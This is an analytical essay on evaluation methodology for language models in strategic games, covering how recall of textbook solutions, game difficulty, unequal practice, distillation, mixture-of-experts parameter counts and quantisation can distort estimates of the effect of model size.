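Suppose two models reason equally well and solve 40% of the games whose solutions they haven't memorised. On a test of ten textbook games, the small model has memorised three solutions and the large one eight. On average, the small model will get 3 + 0.4 × 7 = 5.8 answers right and the large one 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 8.8, a gap of 30 percentage points due entirely to recall.

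There is good evidence that larger models remember more of their training text. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2022) found that larger models within a family reproduced more of it word for word. The study did not cover games, however, and reciting a passage is different from using a remembered solution. More recent evidence is indirect. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou et al., 2026) cites a 2025 study by Stringli and colleagues in which larger models could fail even more than smaller ones when a task redefined familiar things. Stronger memories of the usual definitions would explain this.

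Newer models have a simpler advantage because their training text can include whatever people published since the previous generation. This affects even tests designed to prevent recall. Georgousis and colleagues put the code for their altered games online, so later models may have been trained on it.

If recall produced a gain, the gain should shrink when the remembered answer stops working. Researchers can change a familiar game in several ways, which remove progressively more of what a model could remember:

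| Change | What a model can still use |
|---|---|
| Rename the actions | The remembered solution, if it recognises the payoffs |
| Change the payoffs but keep the equilibrium | The remembered solution, which is still correct |
| Change the equilibrium | The method of solving such games |
| Generate a new game | General knowledge of games |

### Renaming the actions

Georgousis and colleagues altered the prisoner's dilemma and rock-paper-scissors. They tested six models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large. Claude 3.7 and Claude 4 played both with and without extended thinking, giving eight model settings. Matches lasted 16 rounds in the prisoner's dilemma and 24 in rock-paper-scissors. The opponents were copies of the same model and four simple programs, including one that played the equilibrium and one that repeated a fixed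 cycle of moves. Most pairings had five runs, but there were only two when the model chose its move by majority vote over several answers.

In the renamed prisoner's dilemma, "cooperate" became "stag" and "defect" became "hare", with the payoffs unchanged. The published results for this version can't be right as captioned. Mutual cooperation earned 4 points a round, or 64 over the match, yet the results show many copies earning 96 against each other, which is the total for mutual cooperation in another version that pays 6 points a round. The results captioned as changing both names and payoffs reach only 64, so the two captions appear to be swapped.

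With the swapped captions corrected, the results show that renaming made little difference to most models. Claude 3.5 and Llama cooperated with their copies in every round under both sets of names. Mistral Large's score against its copies, with a plain prompt, fell from about 60 points to between 39 and 53. The paper's discussion attributes large swings in Claude 4's and DeepSeek R1's scores to the new names, but the corrected captions show that those swings occurred when the payoffs changed.

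Rock-paper-scissors gave much stronger evidence of recall. The moves kept their names, but each winning relation was reversed, so scissors beat rock, rock beat paper and paper beat scissors. The most useful opponent is the program that plays a fixed cycle, because a model that works out the cycle can win every round and score 24. Random play averages 0. A model that predicts every move but answers with the usual counter loses every round and scores −24. A clearly negative average therefore suggests that the model is applying the old rules, not just that it is confused.

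The table gives average points against this program. The first two columns and the last come from plain prompts, and the third from a prompt to think step by step:

| Model | Original game | Reversed rules | Reversed rules, step by step | Rock against paper counts triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 6.0 | −4.4 | −9.0 | −4.0 |
| Claude 3.7 | 13.6 | −12.4 | 18.4 | 35.0 |
| Claude 3.7, thinking | 19.6 | 2.2 | 8.8 | 28.0 |
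| Claude 4 | 18.2 | −2.6 | 15.8 | 34.4 |
| Claude 4, thinking | 19.2 | −7.2 | 12.8 | 30.6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.8 | −7.4 | −4.0 | 13.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.8 | −7.4 | −8.2 | 15.2 |
| Mistral Large | 20.8 | −12.4 | −6.2 | 34.8 |

With plain prompts, all eight settings made a profit in the original game and seven made a loss under the reversed rules. Scores varied widely between runs, and only the losses of Claude 3.5, DeepSeek R1 and Mistral Large differ significantly from zero on a standard test, so the agreement across models is stronger evidence than any single average.

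Claude 3.7 went from −12.4 to 18.4 when the prompt asked for step-by-step thinking (third column), so the same weights could play the reversed game well. The losses therefore suggest that familiar names influenced its choices, but they don't prove that it could rely on nothing else. It isn't clear that longer reasoning caused the improvement, because the paper gives a limit of 50 output tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning.

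Misleading names are also a harsher test than neutral ones. People would probably make mistakes too if rock lost to scissors. Neutral names, such as the letters in Affonso's prompts, remove the familiar cue without adding a false one. But a model may still recognise a prisoner's dilemma from the order of its payoffs, so good play under neutral names doesn't rule out recall.

### Changing the payoffs and the equilibrium

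Changing the numbers in a payoff table doesn't rule out recall if the remembered answer is still correct. Georgousis and colleagues used an unaltered prisoner's dilemma that adds one point to every payoff in the game given earlier, so mutual cooperation earns 4 instead of 3. Defection still dominates, so a model that had memorised "always defect" would give the right answer for a single round without reading the table.

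Their other set of payoffs does change the solution. It turns the game into a stag hunt. Two cooperators get 6 each, two defectors get 2 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the cooperator gets 1. Defecting is no longer better against a cooperator. The game has two equilibria in which both players make a fixed choice, one where both cooperate and one where both defect.

Several models earned the maximum of 96 points against their copies in this game, which the paper interprets as sensitivity to the new incentives. But Claude 3.5, Claude 3.7 and Llama had also cooperated with their copies in every round of the original prisoner's dilemma. A model that always cooperated, whatever the payoffs, would score 64 in the prisoner's dilemma and 96 in this game. Showing sensitivity would require a change in choices, such as defecting in a single-round prisoner's dilemma and cooperating in a stag hunt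 with a partner known to cooperate.

The altered rock-paper-scissors has a more interesting solution. Paper still beats rock, but the winner now gains 3 points and the loser loses 3. The other winning combinations still count 1. Suppose an opponent plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities r, p and s. The expected payoffs of the three replies are:

- rock: s − 3p
- paper: 3r − s
- scissors: p − r

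At equilibrium, the three expected payoffs must be equal, or a player could gain by playing the best move more often. Both players face the same rules and their payoffs sum to zero, so each expected payoff is 0. This gives s = 3p, s = 3r and p = r. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the equilibrium is 1/5 rock, 1/5 paper and 3/5 scissors.

The extra weight goes to scissors, the one move with no part in the tripled outcome, because rock has become dangerous to play. If players choose rock less often, paper wins less often and scissors loses less often. Georgousis and colleagues instead expect good players to shift toward the moves with higher rewards. A researcher who followed that rule would credit a model for playing more paper, even though players choose paper less often in equilibrium.

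A player who keeps the textbook mix of one-third each can now lose points on average. Against an opponent who always plays paper, rock loses 3 points, paper ties and scissors wins 1, for an average of (−3 + 0 + 1)/3 = −2/3 of a point per round, or −16 points over 24 rounds. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the same mix would gain an average of 2/3 of a point per round, so whether the mistake loses points depends on the opponent.

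Results against most of the opponents in the experiment could not show whether a model kept to the one-third mix. Every strategy averages zero against a player at the equilibrium, and two copies of a model with the same prompt also average zero because neither has an advantage. These opponents would therefore produce near-zero totals whatever the models did, yet the paper treats such totals as a sign that many models kept to the mix.

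The program with the fixed cycle has a different drawback. Once a model has predicted rock, the best reply is paper in both versions, and only the payoff differs. If the cycle uses each move equally often, perfect play scores 40 points instead of 24, so a model that did not adjust to the new payoffs could still score higher than before. This explains why seven of the eight settings had a positive score in the last column of the table, and it undermines the paper's conclusion that changed payoffs are the harder test.

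Counting moves would give a clearer answer than adding up points. Over five matches of 24 rounds, or 120 choices, a player at the new equilibrium would choose scissors about 72 times, and one using the textbook mix about 40 times, with random variation of around 5 in either case. Asking the model for its move probabilities would also help, since it may calculate the right mix and then fail to randomise.

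### Generating new games

An altered textbook game is still close to something the model knows. Shadarevian and colleagues built GENSTRAT to produce less familiar games on demand. The program assembles two-player card games from parts such as betting rounds, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at an opponent's cards. It varies the deck, the number of cards each player holds, the order of play and the scoring. It then joins the plain-language descriptions of the parts into a rulebook. Researchers can rebuild any game from a single whole number and a set of stored settings.

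One of these games uses the tens, jacks, queens and kings of two suits. Each player starts with three cards and 10 chips, and the hand with the higher total rank wins. But each king loses 3 points, so it is worth the same as a ten, and a pair of jacks gains 3, so it is worth 25 while a pair of queens is worth 24. A model that valued its cards as in poker would misjudge its hand. Players may also pay to peek at a card, swap cards or make a simultaneous choice after the betting.

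Random combinations of rules often make bad games, so the program discards games that last too long, favour one seat too heavily or include rules that almost never matter. It accepted 2,000 of the 12,351 games it tried, and the researchers chose 50 that were as different from one another as possible.

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three more joined in September. Shadarevian and colleagues kept 40,412 matches after removing faulty and incomplete ones. Opponents played each deal twice, switching seats, so neither benefited from a better position. The difference between two models' ratings is the average number of chips by which the higher-rated model should finish ahead. Ratings ranged from +0.72 for GPT-6 Astra to −2.56 for Llama 3.3 70B.

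Llama accounts for most of that range, as the next-lowest rating was −0.55. Newer models didn't always have better ratings either. Claude Fable 5.1, one of the September models, had the same +0.45 rating as Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Fable's estimate is less precise because it played fewer opponents.

A ranking alone doesn't show that any model plays well, so the researchers calculated exact equilibria for 27 of the 50 games. Ten models then played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium strategies. The five strongest broke even, losing an average of 0.004 chips per deal (95% confidence interval: a loss of 0.24 to a gain of 0.28). The three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. Of GPT-6 Astra's individual decisions, 99.1% were as good as any available against the equilibrium.

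This is strong evidence against the idea that models can only repeat known solutions, but it does not show that their strategies were equilibria. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player who always chooses rock also breaks even against an opponent playing the equilibrium, yet loses to anyone who always chooses paper. Models in the card games rarely randomised as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer to the same situation. An opponent who knew a top model's strategy could exploit this. The researchers estimate the gain at only about 0.06 chips per deal, but their calculation assumes the model's other moves follow the equilibrium.

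The games with exact solutions were also mostly the easier ones. The researchers could score individual decisions in only two of the 16 hardest games, because the rest were too large to solve on one machine. The strongest models' share of faultless decisions fell from 98% in the easiest third of games to 93% in those two, and the weakest models' share fell from 89% to 69%.

Shadarevian and colleagues then tested whether the ratings would hold elsewhere. They used the results from the 50 games to predict how models would rank on games that none of them had played:

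| New games | Rank correlation with the prediction |
|---|---|
| Ten more games from the generator | 0.96 |
| Ten generated games without betting | 0.83 |
| Six games of other types, combined | 0.95 |

A correlation of 1 would mean an identical ranking. The last group included a board game, a market and a negotiation, and the agreement remained after the researchers controlled for general capability. They also checked how similar each generated game was to Kuhn poker and Leduc poker, two small poker games common in research. If memories of those games had driven the ranking, the ranking should have been clearest in the games that resembled them. The researchers found no such pattern after allowing for other differences between the games.

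Generating games can introduce errors. Checks after the tournament found a serious software fault and 12 rulebooks that misstated when players paid a hidden cost. Correcting and replaying the affected games moved no model by more than one place.

GENSTRAT acknowledges that a fresh game rules out a memorised solution to that game, but not general knowledge of strategy. A model trained on a great deal of poker could apply what it learned about bluffing and bet sizes to almost any game with cards and chips. Whether that should count as strategic reasoning depends on what the results are for. This knowledge is a real advantage to someone choosing a model, but for someone trying to credit a gain to size, it is another difference in training that could explain the gain.

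### How much of a gain is confined to familiar games

Scores on new games show how well a model plays without a memorised solution, but measuring the effect of recall on a gain requires both familiar and new games. In this invented example, a small and a large model play both:

| | Textbook games | New games |
|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 50% | 45% |
| **Large model** | 85% | 55% |
| **Gain** | 35 points | 10 points |

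The large model scores 35 points higher than the small one on textbook games and 10 points higher on new ones, so 25 of the 35 points are confined to familiar games. Economists call this calculation a difference in differences. It is better than looking only at the large model's 30-point drop from textbook games to new ones, because the small model's 5-point drop gives some idea of how much lower scores on the new games would be anyway.

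The estimate needs a fair number of games. If each model plays 50 games of each kind and the results are independent, the 25-point figure has a standard error of about 13 points, so it is barely distinguishable from zero. With 200 games of each kind, the standard error falls to about 7 points.

A more serious objection is that the new games may simply be harder. Subtracting the small model's drop doesn't solve this, because extra difficulty need not affect both models equally. Suppose that neither model remembers anything, and that the games contain these shares of easy, medium and hard problems:

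| Difficulty | Share of textbook games | Share of new games | Who solves them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50% | 45% | Both models |
| Medium | 35% | 10% | Large model only |
| Hard | 15% | 45% | Neither model |

The small model solves 50% of the textbook games and 45% of the new ones. The large model solves 85% and 55%. These scores are the same as in the first example, but here neither model relied on recall. The large model's score drops by 25 points more than the small model's only because fewer of the new games are medium problems, which the large model can solve and the small model can't.

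Harder games can also widen the gap between models, which can hide recall. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how much the best action in each game depended on what happened later in the deal. The gap between the best and worst models was 1.8 chips in the third of games where later events mattered least and 5.0 chips in the third where they mattered most. Larger stakes may explain some of the increase, but if the new games in the invented example had this effect, the large model's gain on them would look bigger than it should.

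Researchers can fix this by comparing games of equal difficulty. In the example, comparing medium textbook games with medium new games would show that the large model solved every game in both groups. If it had solved the textbook games but failed the new ones, recall would be a much better explanation.

Difficulty has to be measured without using the models' own scores. Otherwise, a game the models remember will look easy, and matching games by difficulty will remove the effect of recall that the researcher is looking for. GENSTRAT's measures would be suitable because they come from simulations with simple programs. They include the number of different situations a player can face, how much later events matter, and how much a slightly wrong move worsens a player's result. GENSTRAT uses them to describe its games, and another team could use them to match each textbook game with a generated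 game of similar difficulty.

Disguised copies offer another way to match. A researcher can take a textbook game, give it neutral names, reorder the actions, and multiply all the payoffs by one positive number. The solution requires the same reasoning as before, although the model may still recognise the game. Generated games are less recognisable but harder to match, so it is worth using both. Suppose the two models had these scores:

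| | Originals | Disguised copies | Generated games |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Small model** | 50% | 48% | 45% |
| **Large model** | 85% | 70% | 55% |
| **Gain** | 35 points | 22 points | 10 points |

The disguise removes 13 points of the gain, and a difference in strategic difficulty can't explain that. The other 12 could come from models recognising games despite the disguise, or from the generated games being harder. Recall would then account for between 13 and 25 points.

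### Giving every model the same practice

Even perfectly matched new games would not control for practice. One model may have trained on thousands of card games and another on very few, even if neither has seen the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) distinguishes training on a test's own questions from training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of problem in the test. Training on the test task isn't cheating, but it makes comparisons misleading when some models have done much more of it than others.

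One proposed solution is to give every model the same additional training on the task before comparing them. Newer models had outperformed older ones with similar pretraining compute on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, but most of that advantage disappeared after equal training on the task. Abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly at a certain model size also emerged more gradually.

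The idea also applies to games. In a hypothetical test, models A and B score 40 and 60 on new card games. A researcher then trains both on the same 1,900 practice games and tests them on another set of new games, where A scores 56 and B scores 63. The gap falls from 20 points to 7, which suggests that much of B's original advantage came from practice that A had lacked. The remaining 7 points could come from model size or from any other difference that the practice didn't remove.

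GENSTRAT makes this feasible because its accepted pool has 1,950 games that the tournament did not use, and the program can create more for the final test. A short course of practice may leave most of B's head start intact, so it helps to repeat the test after several amounts of training. If the gap is still shrinking after the largest amount, the researcher doesn't yet know how much of it practice can remove.

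Testing models after equal practice shows only how they compare with the same preparation. This may differ from how they compare as released, which is what an ordinary test measures. A larger model may also learn more from each practice game, which would be a real effect of size.

In a later chess experiment, Shen and colleagues controlled the models' exposure to the game from the beginning, so no model had an unknown head start. Shadarevian and colleagues removed familiar games from their tests but could not control the models' earlier practice, which depended on how developers had trained them. Giving models equal practice requires retraining them, either through access to their weights or through a developer's fine-tuning service, so it is easiest with openly released models. Some of these come in families of several sizes, so they are also the best models for testing the effect of size.

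## Comparing models of different sizes

Developers often release a model in several sizes under one name. Comparing sizes within such a family is much better than comparing models A and B, because the members share a developer, a release date and usually most of their training data. However, developers try to make each size as good as they can for its cost, which often means using different training methods. Post-training then changes together with the parameter count.

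### Training that changes with size

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), by the Qwen Team at Alibaba, describes a family of eight models with between 0.6 billion and 235 billion parameters. The 32-billion and 235-billion models went through four stages of post-training: training on worked examples of long reasoning, reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, training to answer with or without a thinking phase, and reinforcement learning on more than 20 kinds of task. The second stage alone raised the largest model's score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, from 70.1 to 85.1.

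The other six models got what the team calls "strong-to-weak distillation" instead. They first learned from answers written by larger models. Then each model wrote its own answers, and training moved its next-token probabilities toward those of either the 32-billion or the 235-billion model. The 14-billion and 32-billion models therefore differ in training method as well as size.

Distillation can improve a small model more than reinforcement learning does. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) tested a new form of distillation on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with an 8-billion-parameter teacher. The student's AIME 2024 score rose from 10.0 to above 41 within 150 updates. Reinforcement learning without a teacher reached about 25 in the same number of updates, and 35 after 240. On a set of logic puzzles, a 0.6-billion-parameter student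 outscored its 8-billion-parameter teacher. Comparing only those two puzzle scores would suggest that size doesn't help, even though the student learned from a model 13 times larger.

Scores for the small Qwen3 models show how uneven a size trend can be in a distilled family. *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) lists them as baselines for a later family that also handles images:

| Test | 1.7B | 4B | 8B | Later 4B release |
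|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 42.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 69.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 34.7 | 41.7 | 39.3 | 62.0 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 10.6 | 19.1 | 20.9 | 47.4 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 6.2 | 12.1 | 11.8 | 31.0 |

Doubling the size from 4 billion to 8 billion parameters added 5 points on the knowledge test, but changed each of the other scores by less than 3 points, and two of them fell. The later 4-billion-parameter release scored 26 points higher than the 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025. None of these tests is a game, and the table can't show that distillation kept the other scores so close between the two sizes. But one would expect similar scores if both sizes had learned from the same teacher models.

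Pretraining also varies with model size. The Qwen Team trained every Qwen3 model on about 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 tokens per parameter for the smallest model and about 1,100 for the 32-billion-parameter model. Using equal amounts of text is a fair way to test what a larger model gets from the same data. But the 32-billion-parameter model also took about 53 times as much pretraining compute as the smallest, so a difference between them could come from the extra parameters, the extra compute or both.

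### How different training bends a size trend

Suppose that a family has models with 4, 16 and 64 billion parameters, and that identical post-training would give them strategy scores of 40, 50 and 60. Now suppose that distillation adds 8 points to the smallest model and 4 to the middle one, and that extra reinforcement learning adds 10 to the flagship:

| Post-training | 4B | 16B | 64B | Gain per doubling |
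|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical for all sizes | 40 | 50 | 60 | 5.0 |
| Distillation for the smaller two | 48 | 54 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Extra reinforcement learning for the flagship | 40 | 50 | 70 | 7.5 |
| Both | 48 | 54 | 70 | 5.5 |

Distillation flattens the trend by bringing the small models closer to their teacher, while extra training for the flagship steepens it. When a developer does both, the errors can nearly cancel, so an estimate can be close to the truth by luck. Uneven steps in the trend are a useful warning sign here. Identical training gives equal steps of 10 points, whereas the combination gives a step of 6 and then one of 16, with the larger step where the training method changes.

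The Qwen3 models differ in both ways, and their developer doesn't publish how much each difference contributed at each size. A researcher could still compare the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, since all three went through distillation. But this would show how well models of different sizes learn from larger ones, which is a narrower question than how size affects strategic play.

### Total and active parameters

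A mixture-of-experts model has two sizes, its total parameter count and the number of parameters active for each token. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a mixture-of-experts model contains many blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The larger Qwen3 models of this type have 128 experts per layer and use 8 at a time, so the flagship has 235 billion parameters but only 22 billion active ones. The total determines how much memory the model needs, and the active count determines roughly how much computation it does per token.

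The Qwen Team tested several pretrained models under the same conditions, including this selection:

| Pretrained model | Total parameters | Active parameters | MATH score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671B | 37B | 62.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 402B | 17B | 63.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B | 22B | 71.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 109B | 17B | 51.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72B | 72B | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32B | 32B | 61.6 |

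Qwen2.5-72B is the largest model here by active parameters and the second smallest by total parameters. The scores do not follow the order of either count. The two Llama models have the same number of active parameters but score almost 12 points apart, and Qwen3-32B scores within 2 points of Maverick, which has more than ten times as many total parameters.

Comparisons within one model family are more informative. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, the pretrained Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models perform about as well as dense models with five times as many active parameters, after training on the same data. By that ratio, the model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters should match a dense model of about 15 billion, so its capability lies between what its active and total counts suggest.

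Whether a researcher counts total or active parameters can change a size trend considerably. Suppose dense models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters score 40, 45, 49 and 55 on a set of games, and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion total and 3 billion active parameters scores 52. A straight line fitted to all five scores rises by 4.5 points per doubling in size with the total count, and by 2.2 points with the active count. It is safer to fit the trend to the dense models alone and report the mixture-of-experts model separately with both counts.

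### What size changed in Qwen 2.5

Teo's study, which found that guesses in the beauty contest generally deepened with model size, is the most detailed test of size within one family. It used six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, and varied four other settings: training (pretrained only, or "base", versus instruction-tuned), sampling temperature (five values), numerical precision (two levels), and the description of the game (neutral, cooperative or competitive). The study tested all 360 combinations, so each size appeared equally often with every other setting, and differences in those settings could not be mistaken for an effect of size.

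The main game was a public goods game for four players. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a shared pot. Every token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four players. Contributing a token therefore cost the player a net 0.6 tokens but paid the group 1.6 in total. A player interested only in its own payoff for the round would contribute nothing.

Teo fitted a regression that estimated the effect of each setting while holding the others fixed. For opening contributions, the coefficient was −0.120 for using a base model instead of an instruction-tuned one, and −0.010 for size, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). These coefficients refer to standardised settings, so comparing them directly is slightly misleading. Converting them into tokens shows the effect of moving each setting across its full range:

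| Change | Opening contribution | Average in rounds 6–10 |
|---|---|---|
| Base instead of instruction-tuned | −4.8 | −3.2 |
| 32B instead of 0.5B | −0.6 | −1.9 |
| Temperature of 1.3 instead of 0.2 | +1.2 | −0.7 |
| 8-bit instead of 4-bit precision | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The conversion treats contributions as shares of the 20 tokens, which fits the published standard errors. Instruction tuning changed the opening contribution about eight times as much as a 64-fold increase in size did. Even a modest difference in tuning could therefore outweigh the effect of size on a measure like this one in any model family whose sizes had different post-training.

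The comparison of base and instruction-tuned models has its own confound. The instruction-tuned models were asked to choose an amount, while the base models were given an unfinished sentence to complete, "Round 1: participant P1 places". That difference could account for some of the 4.8-token gap.

A small coefficient for size doesn't mean that all sizes played alike, either. With neutral wording, the instruction-tuned models contributed these average amounts in the final round:

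| 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 15.6 | 12.5 | 8.0 |

The 7-billion-parameter model contributed almost twice as much as the 32-billion-parameter one, but contributions rose and fell between those sizes, so a straight line misses most of the variation. Averaging over the descriptions of the game also hid that the smaller models contributed more when the prompt described a competition, while the larger ones contributed less. This suggests that only the larger models understood the description.

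### Whether the larger models reasoned better

Contributions reflect disposition at least as much as reasoning, so Teo also measured how models responded to other players. The prompt gave the average contribution of the other three, and the model chose its own. The slope of its answers shows how much more it gave for each extra token from the others. For the models, the table gives the lowest and highest slopes across the five temperatures:

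| | 1.5B | 7B | 32B | People who cooperate conditionally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lowest slope** | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.5 |
| **Highest slope** | 0.23 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.7 |

The slope rose with model size at every temperature. The smallest and largest of the three models differ fairly clearly, but the 7-billion-parameter model is hard to distinguish from the 1.5-billion-parameter one because its slopes have standard errors of 0.16 to 0.18.

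The slope is a doubtful counterpart of strategic depth in the public goods game, though Teo treats it as one. Contributing nothing earns the most in a single round whatever the others do, so a player that cared only about its payoff would have a slope of zero. A steeper slope shows that a model responds more to the others' contributions, perhaps because it tends to reciprocate. A model that simply copied the number in the prompt would have a slope of 1. The result is good evidence that the 32-billion-parameter model behaved more like people, but weak evidence that it reasoned further ahead.

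An announced final round is a more direct test, because generosity can no longer encourage others to give later. No model defected, whatever its size. Teo gives details only for the 32-billion-parameter model, which contributed its usual amount at four of the five temperatures, and dismisses the exception as noise. As with Claude Opus 4.6's cooperation in last rounds, the models could have cooperated because they reasoned poorly or because they were willing to give tokens away.

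Teo suggests that last-round defection may require a model larger than 32 billion parameters, since some frontier models in Affonso's study did defect. But those models also came from different developers and had newer post-training, so their play is weak evidence of where a size threshold might lie. The instruction-tuned 32-billion-parameter model did respond to game length in another way, contributing 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when each round had an 80% chance of leading to another than when the game was fixed at ten rounds. The smaller models and all the base models showed no such difference. The response therefore appeared only with both the largest size and instruction tuning, so an average effect of either one would understate it.

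### How numerical precision can imitate depth

Researchers often compress a model so that it fits on their hardware, by storing each weight with fewer bits. This is called quantisation. It had no significant average effect in the public goods game, but it changed one model's guesses in the beauty contest dramatically. The table gives the guesses of the 3-billion-parameter model and the level-k depth that each implies under the formula given earlier:

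| Precision | Guess | Implied depth |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit | 0.91 | 9.9 |
| 8-bit | 44.5 | 0.3 |
| 16-bit | 39.2 | 0.6 |

The model's estimated reasoning depth is almost ten steps at 4-bit precision and less than one at the other two settings. Compression removes information from the weights, so it is very unlikely to have added nine steps of reasoning. A damaged model can give a low number for reasons unrelated to strategy, and the depth formula scores that number the same as one reached by strategic reasoning.

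Compressing a model's weights to fewer bits could easily distort a comparison of sizes. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 64 gigabytes at 16-bit precision and 16 gigabytes at 4-bit, while those of a 3-billion-parameter model take up 6 gigabytes at 16-bit. A researcher with one 24-gigabyte graphics card might compress only the large model, so the two models would differ in precision as well as size. Using the same number of bits for both doesn't fully solve the problem, because the same compression may harm a small model more. Running at least the small models at two precisions would show how much compression affects them.

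The 32-billion-parameter model raises a different doubt about the depth score. It was the largest model tested, yet it guessed 44.44 at every temperature, which implies a depth of only 0.3. A player could also reach 44.44 in two steps of reasoning, though, because it is the upper limit left after two rounds of ruling out guesses that are too high. The formula starts from 50, so it would still give that player a depth of 0.3. Teo's data can't show how the model arrived at its answer, but a written explanation might.

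### Whether Qwen 2.5 had one recipe

Teo chose a single family to hold the developer's training methods constant. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) only partly confirms that they were. It describes one recipe for the family: more than a million instruction examples over two passes, then about 150,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and finally reinforcement learning with eight attempts per question. It does not mention training some sizes by distillation, as was done for Qwen3. It also states that the first stage of fine-tuning for another model, Qwen2.5-Turbo, used the same data and number of training steps as the other Qwen2.5 models.

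In the same passage, the Qwen Team describes its reinforcement learning strategy only as "similar" across models. It doesn't say how many steps each size received or whether training stopped at the same point for all of them. Readers can therefore reasonably infer that fine-tuning was identical across sizes, but they would have to assume the same about the rest of post-training.

The 7-billion-parameter model is also wider than the 3-billion-parameter one but has fewer layers (28 rather than 36), so it processes each token in fewer successive steps. If a model's ability to reason deeply without writing out its work depends partly on its number of layers, parameter count is a poor guide to that ability when comparing these two models.

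Even a shared recipe can change a size trend. On the MATH benchmark, the three largest models scored as follows before and after post-training:

| | 14B | 32B | 72B | Gain from 14B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 55.6 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 6.5 |
| Instruction-tuned | 80.0 | 83.1 | 83.1 | 3.1 |

Post-training added at least 21 points at all three sizes but halved the largest model's lead over the smallest. The two rows come from tests with different prompts, which could explain some of the change. Either way, researchers who report an effect of size need to say at which stage of training they measured it.

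### When the larger model plays far worse

Newer training can easily outweigh size when models come from different families. In GENSTRAT's tournament of generated card games, two openly released models, Gemma 4 31B and the older Llama 3.3 70B, were rated +0.05 and −2.56 chips per game, although Llama has more than twice as many parameters. Shadarevian and colleagues also had the two play each other, and Gemma won by an average of 2.54 chips over 700 pairs of deals. The software never had to replace an illegal move by either model, so the gap doesn't come from faulty answers.

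The gap between the models was 1.5 chips in the easiest third of the games and 3.6 in the hardest third. In another experiment, the prompt revealed the opponent's complete strategy, so the models didn't have to predict it. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible reply and 1 the best, Gemma scored 0.97 and Llama 0.53. At least part of Llama's difficulty was therefore in choosing a good reply, even when given the opponent's strategy.

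Part of Llama's deficit may have little to do with strategy. The rulebooks ranged from about 8,600 to almost 39,000 characters, and Llama did worse with longer ones. Each standard deviation increase in the measure of a game's possible situations was associated with an estimated penalty of 0.51 chips, which fell to 0.20 after controlling for rulebook length. Better handling of long instructions would have raised Llama's score without any improvement in strategic reasoning.

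This comparison shows that a model with more parameters doesn't always play better. It doesn't show that size is unimportant, because Gemma and Llama also differ in developer, age and training. A 70-billion-parameter model with Gemma's training might have beaten both. To estimate the effect of size, researchers have to compare models with the same training.

### Comparisons that isolate size

The simplest improvement is to compare only base models from one family. This removes differences in instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning after pretraining. In families such as Qwen3, every size was also trained on the same amount of text. But base models are hard to test in games, because they continue a text instead of following a request. A researcher can instead give every size the same unfinished text and measure how much probability each model assigns to each legal move.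 A weak result would still be hard to interpret, since the model may contain knowledge that it can't use without further training.

A stronger design gives every size the same post-training. Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, did this for seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They trained both base and instruction-tuned versions and ran every configuration three times. Larger models started out better and also learned more from each problem. The share of wrong answers, L, fell with the amount of training data, D, according to

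log L = −k(N) · log D + E(N), where k(N) = K / (1 + N₀/N)

Here N is the parameter count, E(N) sets the starting level, and k(N) measures how quickly a model learns. K is the upper limit of k, and N₀ is the size at which k reaches half of K. If N₀ were 10 billion, for example, k would keep rising with size but more and more slowly, from 9% of K at 1 billion parameters to 76% at 32 billion and 88% at 72 billion.

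Larger models probably learn faster partly because this type of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem. If all of them fail, there is no better attempt to reinforce. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has only a 15% chance of at least one success in eight attempts, while a model that solves it 20% of the time has an 83% chance. A strong model can therefore learn much more than a weak one from the same training set. Some researchers would count this as a real effect of size, while others would prefer to give each model problems that suit its level.

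"The same training" can mean equal data or equal compute. When Tan and colleagues held compute constant instead of data, the 32-billion-parameter model was initially ahead of the 72-billion-parameter one, because each update took less compute and it could make more of them. They also ordered the problems from easy to hard by how often a 7-billion-parameter model solved them, which may not have suited the other sizes equally well. A study of games should report results for both equal data and equal compute, since the ranking can depend on which is held equal.

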